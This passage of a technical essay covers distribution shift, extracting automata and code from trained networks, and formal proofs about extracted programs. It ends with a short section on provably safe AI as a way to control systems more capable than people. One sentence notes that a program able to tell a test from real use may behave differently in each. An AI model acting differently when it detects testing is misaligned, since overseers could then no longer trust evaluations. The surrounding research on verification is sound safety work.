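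The sepsis rate ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four sites, but a difference in rates alone, known as label shift, would not change the AUC, which compares patients with and without sepsis regardless of how many there are of each. Wong and colleagues point to differences in the kinds of cases. The program did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department, and worse at specialist centres, whose patients were more complex and often developed sepsis later. Differences between the locally adjusted versions may also have contributed.

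Following Epic's advice, the 2026 study ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't yet available. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients, for whom the program had no reliable prediction in time. The program may also have affected which patients were counted as having sepsis, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

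### When the old score predicts the new one

Shifts often lower the accuracy of many programs in a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers and related programs, from simple older methods to deep networks. They plotted each program's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original, rescaling both so that a point gained near 100% counted for more than one gained near 50%. For many pairs of test sets, the programs fell almost exactly on a straight line.

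For 219 classifiers tested on ImageNet and on the new images that Recht and colleagues had gathered, the line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 programs that classified satellite images from later years, the corresponding figure was 98.4%. Training for longer or on more data moved a program along the line but rarely off it. The bounds would allow a much less regular relationship.

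The line helps developers choose between programs, because the one with the better original score usually also does better after the shift. But accuracy can still change, and to predict the new accuracy, a developer also needs to know where the line lies, which takes some labelled examples from the new distribution.

These results are compatible with the wide spread among the 50 copies of ResNet-50. The programs that Miller and colleagues studied had very different original scores, so a broad trend could appear, but the ResNet copies' original scores were almost identical and so were little help in predicting how the copies would rank after the shift.

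Miller and colleagues also found shifts in which accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the new data did not follow a clear line. In one, programs trained to detect breast cancer in tissue images were tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so this was mainly covariate shift. Programs with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of program's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, and altering the training images in many ways only reduced it. The linear relationship was also weaker for some kinds of artificial image noise.

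The relation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) combined wrong training labels with a misleading clue, such as a colour that partly predicted which digit an image showed. Programs that did better on the original distribution also did better on the shifted one when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the programs had fitted all the wrong labels. A developer who knows that the labels are noisy therefore has less reason to trust a ranking of programs by their accuracy on the original distribution.

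### What each design can establish

Langosco and colleagues changed only the coin's position, so they could attribute the failure to that change. The first Michigan study couldn't separate the causes because both the patients and the definition of sepsis had changed. Scoring the same patients under both definitions would have shown how much of the gap came from the definition.

Unlike experiments, field studies can show how often such changes happen outside the laboratory and how large they usually are. But hospitals and researchers choose which tools to validate, so the results in the table may not be typical of all medical software.

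Both designs can miss changes that nobody has thought of. Randomising the coin's position helps only if a designer suspects that position matters, and a field study covers only the changes that occurred while it ran. A program that can tell a test from real use can introduce another shift by behaving differently in the two settings, even when the tester has copied the inputs exactly.

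## Extracting a readable program from a trained network

Held-out tests and stress tests check only a trained network's answers, and nobody can read the weights that produce them. Extraction turns the network into a program that a person can read, such as an automaton, a formula or ordinary code.

An extracted program is faithful if it gives the same answers as the network, whether or not those answers are correct. If the network is faulty, a faithful program has the same faults, which is useful because a reader may spot them. A correct program extracted from a faulty network is misleading, because its reader will think that the network works.

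The two ten-bit adders illustrate both possibilities. Each passes some memory from one position to the next. The correct adder needs only two states, to remember whether there is a carry. The faulty one must also track how far a carry from position 1 has travelled, which takes about a dozen states. Anyone shown the larger machine would ask what the extra states were for. But the two machines agree on 99.95% of input pairs, so a careless extraction could return the two-state machine for either adder.

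### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state vector, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. A network that classifies strings as valid or invalid does so from the last vector. A finite automaton does the same job with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol.

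*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to extract a state machine from a trained network by treating each state vector the network reaches as a state and recording where each symbol leads from there. This works when different strings lead to identical vectors. In larger networks they rarely do, so earlier methods divided the space of possible vectors into regions in advance and treated each region as a state. For a vector of 50 numbers, cutting each number's range in half already produces 2⁵⁰ regions.

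In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) avoided a fixed division of the network's state space by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is valid. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample. L* uses membership queries to work out which beginnings of strings can share a state. Two beginnings need different states if adding the same ending to both makes one string valid and the other invalid.

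Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher. It can answer a membership query by classifying the string. It can't answer an equivalence query, and checking every string is impossible, so the method approximates the answer:

1. L* proposes an automaton that fits the network's answers so far.
2. The method builds a second automaton from the network's state vectors, with one state for each region of the vector space. At first, a single region covers the whole space.
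3. It explores the two automata side by side, looking for a string on which they disagree.
4. It runs the network on that string. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions and starts exploring again.
5. When it finds no more disagreements, it accepts L*'s automaton. If time runs out first, it returns the latest proposal.

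Every counterexample found this way is real, because the method has run the network on it. Acceptance is weaker evidence, since the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues say that convergence does not guarantee equivalence. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a language that needs five states. The published averages suggest that this automaton matched the network on only about four-fifths of short strings.

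The method usually did much better. It recovered the right automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the Tomita grammars, a benchmark of seven small languages of 0s and 1s. It converged on exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to networks with very large or infinite sets of input symbols, using records of the network's runs instead of queries.

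### Perfect scores and misclassified strings

Weiss and colleagues also trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. Each correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings, in which parentheses were nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so L* produced a series of automata, each correct to one level deeper than the last. For one of the networks, though, the next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

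An equivalence check that tried random strings found no such error. In 400 seconds it reached only automata that handled two levels of nesting for one network and three for the other, while the guided search reached eight for both. Random strings are rarely balanced, so they seldom test deep nesting.

Three other networks scored perfectly on both their training strings and held-out tests, but the method found errors in all of them.

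| Task | Training strings | Test strings | A string the network wrongly accepted | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 2,000 | 25.net | It has no @ sign |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 20,000 | 2,000 | aca11 | It stops at 1 |
| Lists in a simple data format | 20,000 | 2,000 | [S,T,0,] | Nothing follows the last comma |

These errors don't contradict the test results. By the 3/*k* rule, 2,000 tests without an error imply an error rate below about 0.15%, but only for strings produced the same way as the test strings. For the email task, the researchers generated valid addresses and changed a few characters in them to make invalid ones. A network can do very well on that mixture without learning that every address needs an @ sign. The counterexamples don't show how often such a network would fail in use, because the method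 searches for disagreements rather than sampling the strings users would enter.

The digits task also shows the danger of stopping early. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language. A researcher who had stopped there would have had a readable, correct program and a good reason to trust the network. The search continued, and 85 seconds later it found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the end of the 400-second limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states, although seven are enough for the task. The extra states reflect the network's behaviour, because L* adds a state only when the network's outputs on particular strings require it.

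In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) return to random sampling for the equivalence check, because it needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. Their method therefore also works on transformers, which have no single state vector that passes from symbol to symbol. For the *i*-th automaton that the learner proposes, it draws

*n*(*i*) = (1/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + *i* ln 2)

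random inputs and accepts the automaton if it matches the network on all of them. This is the 3/*k* rule with a correction for repeated attempts. With *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, the first proposal has to pass 369 tests and the tenth 993. There is then at most a 5% chance that the method accepts an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. The two adders disagree much less often than that.

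Da Silva and Yovine also found a gap in an earlier method for languages with nested brackets. That method recorded every string with unmatched brackets as rejected without checking the network's output, so the grammar it produced could look perfect even if the network accepted some of those strings. When the new learner tested such strings on the network, the automaton for one transformer trained on balanced brackets grew from two states to as many as 53. One wrongly accepted string proves that the network has not learned a language of properly matched brackets. Da Silva and Yovine treat finding no such strings as weaker evidence, because the learner chooses which strings to test.

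### Code from recurrent networks

An automaton with hundreds of states is explicit but hard to read. Michaud and colleagues designed their method, MIPS, to produce short Python programs, including the ten-step addition loop. MIPS also starts from a recurrent network, which at each step computes a new state vector from the old one and the next input, then computes an output from the new vector. MIPS looks for a formula for each calculation, in four stages.

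The first is the search for the smallest network that scores 100%, since a small network is more likely to have a simple mechanism.

The second stage simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights produce the same answers, because a network can store its memory in any coordinate system as long as its other weights compensate. Suppose the new state vector is *Wh* + *Vx* + *b*, where *h* is the old vector and *x* the input. For any invertible matrix *A*, a network with weights *AWA*⁻¹, *AV* and *Ab* stores *Ah* where the original stored *h*, and adjusting the output weights restores the original answers. MIPS chooses *A* to make the weights as simple as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, Michaud and colleagues first obtained five interlocking updates with constants such as 198 and 483. After simplification, the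 program stored the last five numbers and added them.

Next, MIPS runs the network on its training examples and looks for a pattern in the state vectors. For the addition network, about 10,000 vectors fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of a sum bit and a carry bit. In other networks, the vectors lie on a grid and stand for whole numbers. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be relabelled 1, 2, 4 and 5.

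Once every vector has a label, a lookup table can describe each of the network's two calculations. The last stage searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a standard Python loop. For the adder, these formulas were the two rules of the ripple-carry method.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a fully accurate program for 32. This success rate applies only to networks that already worked, because the researchers dropped every task on which training had failed to reach 100% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of the same tasks, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Current language models would solve many more, but they write new code for the task, which doesn't show what a particular network has learned.

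The successes stopped abruptly as tasks became more complex. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for failure:

- **Noise and non-linearity.** The state vectors nearly form a grid, but MIPS gives a few of them the wrong whole number. The lookup table then contains errors, and no simple formula fits it exactly. This happened with a task that subtracts the size of the previous number from the size of the current one. A person could probably have guessed the formula despite the errors.
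- **Continuous computation.** Some networks store information as a quantity that varies smoothly, so there are no clusters to find. The networks that reported the most common number in a list worked this way.

MIPS doesn't separately test whether the extracted program is faithful to the network. The network scores 100% on its test batch and the program scores 100% on the task, so both are right wherever the researchers checked, but they could differ elsewhere. MIPS finds its clusters in a finite set of examples and then picks the shortest formula. If a network had the faulty adder's exception and none of those examples triggered it, MIPS could return an addition loop without the exception. The researchers used Dafny to prove that the loop they extracted adds correctly, but that proof doesn't show that the network does.

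Other researchers build networks that are easier to extract from. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the Discrete Transformer, whose parts each do one simple job. Some copy a value from another position, and others do arithmetic on two values at a time. During training, the network's choices about which values to use gradually harden from weighted mixtures into single selections. A search program then fits a formula to each arithmetic part. From a network that compares the last two bits, it recovered

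*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂,

which is the exclusive-or written as ordinary arithmetic.

The Discrete Transformer can also work with quantities that vary smoothly, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. Its extracted programs matched MIPS's perfect accuracy on most of the shared tasks. The exceptions included addition of bits (99%), balanced parentheses (98%) and division by three (67%). The program for adding bits looked like an adder but still gave some wrong answers. The approach also can't explain a network that has already been trained in the usual way.

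### Programs from transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers of a standard design, similar to GPT-2. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The team's version, D-RASP, has four main operations:

- *Select* gives a score to each pair of positions in the input.
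- *Aggregate* uses those scores to take a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions.
- An element-wise operation transforms the information at each position separately.
- *Project* turns the result into a score for each possible next symbol.

The method first rewrites the whole transformer in D-RASP. Each layer adds its results to a running total, so the total is a sum of contributions that can each be traced back through the layers to a symbol, a position or the output of an element-wise step. D-RASP gives each of these paths its own variable. In the first layer, for example, the score for a pair of positions comes from multiplying two sums, each with a symbol part and a position part. Multiplying out gives four terms, and each becomes one line of the program.

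Layer normalization gets in the way of this separation. It is a standard step that divides the numbers at each position by a measure of their spread, which differs from input to input. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed multiplier can replace the division:

(*x* − mean)/spread × *γ* + *β* becomes (*x* − mean) × *γ*′ + *β*.

If this replacement changes nothing, the team's theorem guarantees that the D-RASP program computes exactly what the transformer does. In practice the replacement is approximate, so the researchers fit the multiplier and measure how much the answers change.

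The resulting program is usually far too long to read. A transformer with one layer and four attention heads (the parts that gather information from other positions) becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. The second stage looks for a small part of the program that is enough to reproduce the transformer's answers. It attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while changing the output as little as possible. It works in steps, starting with whole components, so it never has to write out millions of lines. Finally, it replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations wherever the answers stay nearly the same. The two transformers above had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both shrank to the same three-line program, which counts the characters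 and picks the one with the highest count.

The theorem's guarantee no longer holds after pruning, so the researchers check the short program by sampling. They run it and the transformer on random inputs of up to 150 symbols and count an input as a match only if the two make the same prediction at every position that matters for the task. They call a program faithful if at least 90% of inputs match, a threshold they chose by common sense, and select the shortest program that reaches it.

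### Which transformers had short programs

The team trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They expected to find short programs only in transformers that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked the two.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of those, decompiled | Of the rest, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
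| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The table counts the best transformer for each task. Binary addition was one of the tasks without a successful transformer. The best network got only half the sums right at the lengths it had trained on, and almost none at longer lengths.

One of the extracted programs copies a list in which no symbol occurs twice. It first records beside each symbol the one that came before it. To continue the copy, it takes the last symbol it wrote, finds the place in the original list with that symbol recorded beside it, and writes the symbol there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the copy has reached 23, the program finds that 6 came after 23 and writes 6. A reader can see that this rule would fail if 23 appeared twice, because it would match two places and not determine which to use. A held-out test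 containing only lists without repeats would not reveal this limit.

The link between short programs and success on longer inputs is not exact. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of a transformer for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed, and found exceptions in both directions. On one task, which interleaves three sequences of bits and asks for the most common bit in each, none of the ten copies passed the test on the longest inputs, but two could be decompiled. On another, copying strings with repeated symbols but no repeated pairs, all ten passed but only seven could be decompiled.

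The researchers also tested whether some transformers couldn't be decompiled because the program had to match their erratic answers on long inputs. They took six transformers that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor at the longest lengths, and tried to match their answers only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled, but their programs didn't match the transformers on longer inputs and so couldn't explain why the transformers failed there. The other three still couldn't be decompiled, so even their good answers seem to come from a mechanism with no short D-RASP program.

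### Evidence without a proof

All three methods rely on sampling to show that the extracted program matches the network, but they compare different things.

| Method | What the researchers compared | Where they checked | Typical result or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Automaton with network | Training strings and random strings of several lengths | Over 99% when the network had a small automaton |
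| Michaud and colleagues | Program and network, each with the right answers | Test examples for the task | 100% for both |
| Huang and colleagues | Program with network | Random inputs of up to 150 symbols | At least 90% |

The limits of held-out testing apply to these comparisons too. The correct adder would count as a faithful description of the faulty one under the 90% threshold, or even a 99.9% threshold. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to understand a network's general approach, but finding a rare fault requires a much stricter comparison.

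Extraction gives its strongest evidence when it exposes a wrong rule. Anyone can type "25.net" into the email network and see it accepted, without trusting L* or the automaton that led to that input. A readable program can also help testers choose inputs. The copying program, for example, points to lists with repeats, but the tester still has to run the network on them because it may differ from the program there.

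A failure to extract a readable program can also be informative. Weiss and colleagues found that when a network had learned the wrong rule, extraction soon produced counterexamples and then ever larger automata, until time ran out. Huang and colleagues regard their failed extractions as a finding about transformers, since networks without a short program tended to fail on longer inputs.

A failure to decompile a transformer might even be a sign of errors that a test has missed. In one of Huang and colleagues' formal languages, a string of 0s, 1s and 2s is valid if only 2s come after its last 0. Their transformer scored 100% at every length, but they couldn't decompile it. Earlier research had found that transformers struggle to learn an equivalent task perfectly, and theory predicts that a closely related version of RASP can't express the language. Huang and colleagues suggest that their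 test may have lacked hard enough examples.

This inference is risky because extraction can fail for reasons unrelated to errors in the network. The method decompiled transformers that check brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep. It failed on the depth-3 network, which also had a perfect score, because that network depended on layer normalization in a way the method couldn't replace. MIPS failed on networks that got every test answer right, and L* can never finish on a network that handles unlimited nesting correctly.

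The main objection to this work is that it deals with small networks and artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues' transformers had at most four layers, and MIPS's networks needed state vectors of at most 81 numbers. Selection also raised the success rates, since Michaud and colleagues discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn, and Huang and colleagues reported the best transformer for each task. Nobody needs a neural network to sort a list or add two numbers, because programmers wrote correct code for both decades ago.

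Researchers choose such tasks because they know the right rule and can recognise a wrong one. They have no such rule for identifying cats in photographs, and even a perfectly faithful program for a network that does this might be too long to read. Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as a proof of concept. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be reducible to a short program because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that parts of one could be, because researchers have already found the mechanism behind the list-copying program in real language models.

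## What a proof about an extracted program establishes

Once extraction has turned a network into a few lines of code, researchers can try to prove that the code is correct. They first choose a declared domain, the set of inputs the proof must cover. They then argue that the code meets its specification on all those inputs, and a proof checker accepts the argument only if each step follows from the ones before it. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that the addition loop MIPS had extracted from their network was correct. The reasoning behind such a proof is short enough to follow on paper.

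### Proving the adder correct

A proof about a loop usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. For the ripple-carry adder, the invariant is that after *i* positions

output so far + carry × 2^*i* = sum of the inputs' rightmost *i* digits.

In the earlier example, 619 + 197, the rightmost four binary digits of the inputs are 1011 and 0101, or 11 and 5 in decimal. After four positions the adder has written four 0s and holds a carry of 1. The left-hand side is therefore 0 + 1 × 16, which equals 11 + 5.

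Before the first pass, no digits have been processed, so the output, the carry and the sum are all 0 and the invariant holds. We still need to show that each pass preserves it. Let *a* and *b* be the input bits in the next position, *c* the incoming carry, *r* the new sum bit and *c*′ the new carry. The total *a* + *b* + *c* can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the two ripple-carry rules give *r* and *c*′ in each case.

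| *a* + *b* + *c* | Sum bit *r* | New carry *c*′ | *r* + 2*c*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first and last columns always match, so *a* + *b* + *c* = *r* + 2*c*′. A 1 in this position is worth 2^*i*. The pass adds *r* × 2^*i* to the output and replaces a carry worth *c* × 2^*i* with one worth 2*c*′ × 2^*i*. The left-hand side of the invariant therefore grows by (*r* + 2*c*′ − *c*) × 2^*i*, which equals (*a* + *b*) × 2^*i*. The right-hand side grows by the same amount, because it now includes the digits *a* and *b*.

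After ten passes, the output plus 1,024 times the carry equals the sum of the two inputs. If the adder writes the last carry as an eleventh digit, its answer is correct. The proof doesn't depend on the number ten, so it also covers numbers with a thousand digits.

The faulty adder breaks the invariant at the tenth position. After nine positions of 341 + 683, it has written nine 0s and has a carry of 1, which is worth 512. The invariant still holds, because the rightmost nine digits of the inputs are worth 341 and 171, which add up to 512. The tenth position contains a 0 and a 1, so the total with the carry is 2. The rules require a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1, but the faulty adder writes 1 and carries 0. The left-hand side of the invariant is now 512 and the right-hand side is 1,024.

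An attempt to prove the faulty adder correct would fail at this exception in its code, because the proof would have to show that no input reaches the exception, and 512 pairs do. Random tests may miss the fault, but a proof has to cover every branch of the code, however rarely it runs.

### The version that Dafny checked

Dafny can't parse Python, so Michaud and colleagues rewrote the loop by hand. The Python function has 12 lines and treats bits as the numbers 0 and 1. The Dafny listing has 113 lines, including conversions and annotations for the checker, and stores bits as true or false. It also fills the output with "false" before it starts adding. But each pass of the loop makes the same two updates in the same order. It sets the sum bit to the exclusive-or of three bits, then sets the carry according to whether more than one of them is true. Because the proof covers only the Dafny version,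 a reader has to compare the two, which takes a few minutes.

The team's invariant defines the carry using the input bits and sum bit at the position just finished, without referring to the numerical value of the output. There is a carry if at least one input bit was 1, except when the two input bits differed and the sum bit was 1. This rule is correct because two 1s always produce a carry and two 0s never do. When the input bits differ, a sum bit of 1 means that no carry came in, so none goes out. Dafny's automated prover then shows that the finished output matches the language's built-in addition of ten-bit numbers.

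The declared domain is pairs of inputs with exactly ten bits each. The Dafny proof therefore doesn't show that the loop correctly adds "any" binary numbers, as the paper's main text claims, although the ripple-carry method itself can. The Python loop always makes ten passes, so it would ignore half of each list if given two 20-bit lists, and it would stop with an error on lists shorter than ten bits. It would also accept a 2 among the digits and could copy it into the answer. The Dafny version can't receive a 2, so its proof doesn't cover that case.

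### Running every input

A simpler proof is possible for numbers this small. A tester can run the program on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers and check each answer. If every answer is right, the program is correct on the whole domain. This is a proof by cases, with one case for each pair. It needs no invariant, and it needs no translation because the tester runs the Python loop itself. A laptop can finish it in seconds.

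An exhaustive test still depends on a correct answer key and on a script that visits every input pair. The program must also give the same answer each time it sees the same input, because the test would not catch a program that counted its calls and began to fail after the two-millionth.

The same check works on a network. The addition network also takes ten-bit inputs, and Michaud and colleagues tested it on batches of 65,536, each covering at most a sixteenth of the possible pairs. Testing it on every possible pair would have shown whether the network itself adds correctly, without extracting a program or using Dafny.

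Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the inputs grow, while the proof by invariant stays the same length.

### What the proof adds about the network

Suppose that a proof shows an extracted program to be equal to its target function on every input in the domain. Any input that the network gets wrong is then one on which the network and the program disagree, and the reverse is also true. For any distribution of inputs from the domain,

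network's error rate = rate at which the network and the program disagree.

Researchers can estimate how often the network and the extracted program disagree by running both on *k* sampled inputs and comparing their answers. Since the program's answers are correct, this is a held-out test of the network. If all the answers match, the 3/*k* rule gives the same upper bound on the network's error rate as an ordinary held-out test with *k* inputs, so the proof adds nothing to what the researchers know about the network.

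If a network had learned the faulty adder and MIPS missed the fault, Dafny would accept the extracted loop and the proof would be valid, but the network would still give 512 for 341 + 683.

If the program is not perfect, the equation becomes an inequality:

network's error rate ≤ program's error rate + disagreement rate.

A proof can reduce the first term on the right to zero, but it leaves the second unchanged.

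Extraction reveals more than a list of matching answers. It shows that the network's memory has four states and that they follow the rules of addition, which is a reason to expect right answers on untried inputs and may justify more confidence than sampling alone. But this evidence comes from examining the network, so a researcher who recognised the two rules on sight would have it without proving anything.

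The proof makes the program a reliable answer key. The tester can use it to label millions of new inputs with almost no effort, including inputs from the deployment distribution, and so can run a much larger test or repeat the test after a shift. This is more useful for tasks where people can state the rule but are slow to work out the answers than for addition, where any calculator would do.

The proof is most useful when the extracted program replaces the network. Users then run the code that the proof covers, and the guarantee holds for every input in the domain, however rare. A correct adder stays correct even if one call in fifty starts adding 1 to 1023. Concept shift can still cause errors, but covariate shift and label shift cannot while the inputs stay inside the domain. How faithfully the program copied the network no longer matters, because the network was only a way to find the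 program. The adder that researchers extracted from a Discrete Transformer was right 99% of the time, so it could not be proved correct and would stay out of use.

Replacing the network with the extracted program requires a complete program, which MIPS often failed to produce. The alternative is to keep the network and prove that it agrees with the program on every input. The proof about the program then applies to the network too, but proving agreement means reasoning about the network's weights and arithmetic.

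### What the specification leaves out

Even when users run the proved program, the proof covers only what its specification states. Dafny's built-in addition of ten-bit numbers discards the eleventh bit, so 0 is the correct answer to 341 + 683 under the adder's specification. The team wanted this rule because they had trained their network to give ten-bit outputs. A user who expected ordinary sums would get wrong answers for nearly half of all pairs, even though the proof is valid.

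Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) gives an idea of how often formal statements differ from their intended meaning. Aleph is an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, the language Amrollahi and colleagues used for their benchmark. The company ran it on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university mathematics competition problems, with access to both the English and formal versions of each. Aleph solved all 672, but in 28 of them, about 4%, it found that the formal version did not match the English and corrected it. The company's staff checked each correction by hand. Competition problems are short and precise, so mismatches are probably more common when formalizing requests for ordinary software, which also often lack a clear English version to compare with.

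A proof can also cover fewer inputs than its readers assume. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about SymCrypt, a library that Windows uses for encryption. One function transforms a list of 256 sixteen-bit numbers. The theorem about it applies only if the list represents a valid polynomial, which the calling code must ensure. If a specification's conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a list to have both ten digits and eleven, no input meets them and every program satisfies the specification.

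A program can return the right result and still fail other requirements. For example, an encryption program can leak a secret key if its running time depends on the key. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. The proof tool covers every input but has no built-in check on timing, so the researchers added separate timing tests.

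For many neural network tasks, such as recognising faces, nobody can write a full specification. Even if researchers extracted a perfectly faithful program from a face recogniser, they would have no statement of the right answers to prove it against. They could prove narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness never changes the answer, but this would not show that the answers are right, since a program that gave every face the same name would also have that property.

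### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often object that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes verification impossible. The theorem is about properties of what programs compute, such as "adds correctly". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

If a procedure could tell whether any given program is a correct adder, it could also tell whether any program stops. To test a program *Q* on a particular input, we could write a new program that runs *Q* on that input, ignores the result, and then adds two numbers correctly. The new program is a correct adder exactly when *Q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether any given program stops, so no procedure can recognise every correct adder either.

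The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is correct, as the adder shows. It also allows a tool that is sometimes inconclusive. Dafny, for example, either proves a program correct or reports that it could not. Developers can reject every program without a proof. They will discard some correct programs, but they won't accept an incorrect one as long as the tool is sound.

Rice's theorem also depends on programs that might run for ever. If a program accepts a finite number of inputs and always stops within a known time, running it on all of them decides the question. This is true of the ten-bit adders, and of a trained network with a fixed number of layers and a limit on the length of its inputs. A large network can't be checked exhaustively because it has too many possible inputs, not because of Rice's theorem.

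### Proofs written by AI

For decades the main practical obstacle to proof was the labour it took. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code. Kleppmann expected AI to remove this obstacle because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model often writes nonsense. The hard part would then be knowing whether the proved properties were the ones people cared about.

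The effort required fell quickly over the following year. According to Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the part of Move, a language for blockchain programs, that enforces the language's rules for sharing data. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude wrote the routine parts of the proofs, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

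In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied AI agents to the code behind the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how the system works:

1. An agent drafts specifications in Lean with guidance from people, who must approve them.
2. A separate set of definitions states what each machine instruction does, so that the proofs apply to the compiled program.
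3. Other agents write proofs without human help.
4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof during a four-week project. The theorems cover how two people set up a secure conversation and how their keys change as they exchange messages. They also cover forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone steals a key later, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access.

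The proofs don't cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small command-line program linked to Signal's code library, left out key generation, and assumed that the underlying encryption methods are secure. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the proof also excluded group chats, the phone apps, and leaks through timing or power use, and that Google calls the method computationally demanding.

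A commenter on Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) asked who would read six million lines of proof. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel checks them. People do have to trust the specifications and the definitions of the machine instructions, which total about 26,000 lines, or two to three paperbacks by the commenter's estimate of about 10,000 lines each. A mistake in those lines could make the conclusion wrong even if every proof is valid. According to DeepMind's account, which Schneier quotes, experts reviewed every specification, and the agents picked out about 1% of the code for a second look.

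The team also checked that its specifications could catch real faults. It put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies of the program, and the system proved that each copy violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't empty, but catching two known bugs doesn't show that the specifications cover everything a user would want.

Microsoft takes similar precautions with SymCrypt. Agents write the proofs, while people concentrate on the specifications, which follow the published encryption standards almost line by line. The specifications are runnable programs, and engineers test them on official examples with known answers because there is nothing more formal to prove them against. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean automatically, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand, as was necessary for the adder.

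People designed Signal's library and SymCrypt, so neither is a learned program. But an AI system that can verify them should have little trouble with a 12-line loop. For extracted programs, writing the proof is now probably easier than obtaining a complete program or stating what it should do.

### Proof as a route to safe AI

Some researchers want to use this combination of extraction and proof to control AI systems more capable than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that only proof can guarantee such control. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a short and simple program can check it, so people can safely use a proof from an AI they don't trust. In their plan, neural networks discover useful methods, other tools extract those methods as code, and people run only code that comes with a proof. Tegmark also helped develop MIPS, and Michaud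 and colleagues name provably safe AI as their ultimate goal.

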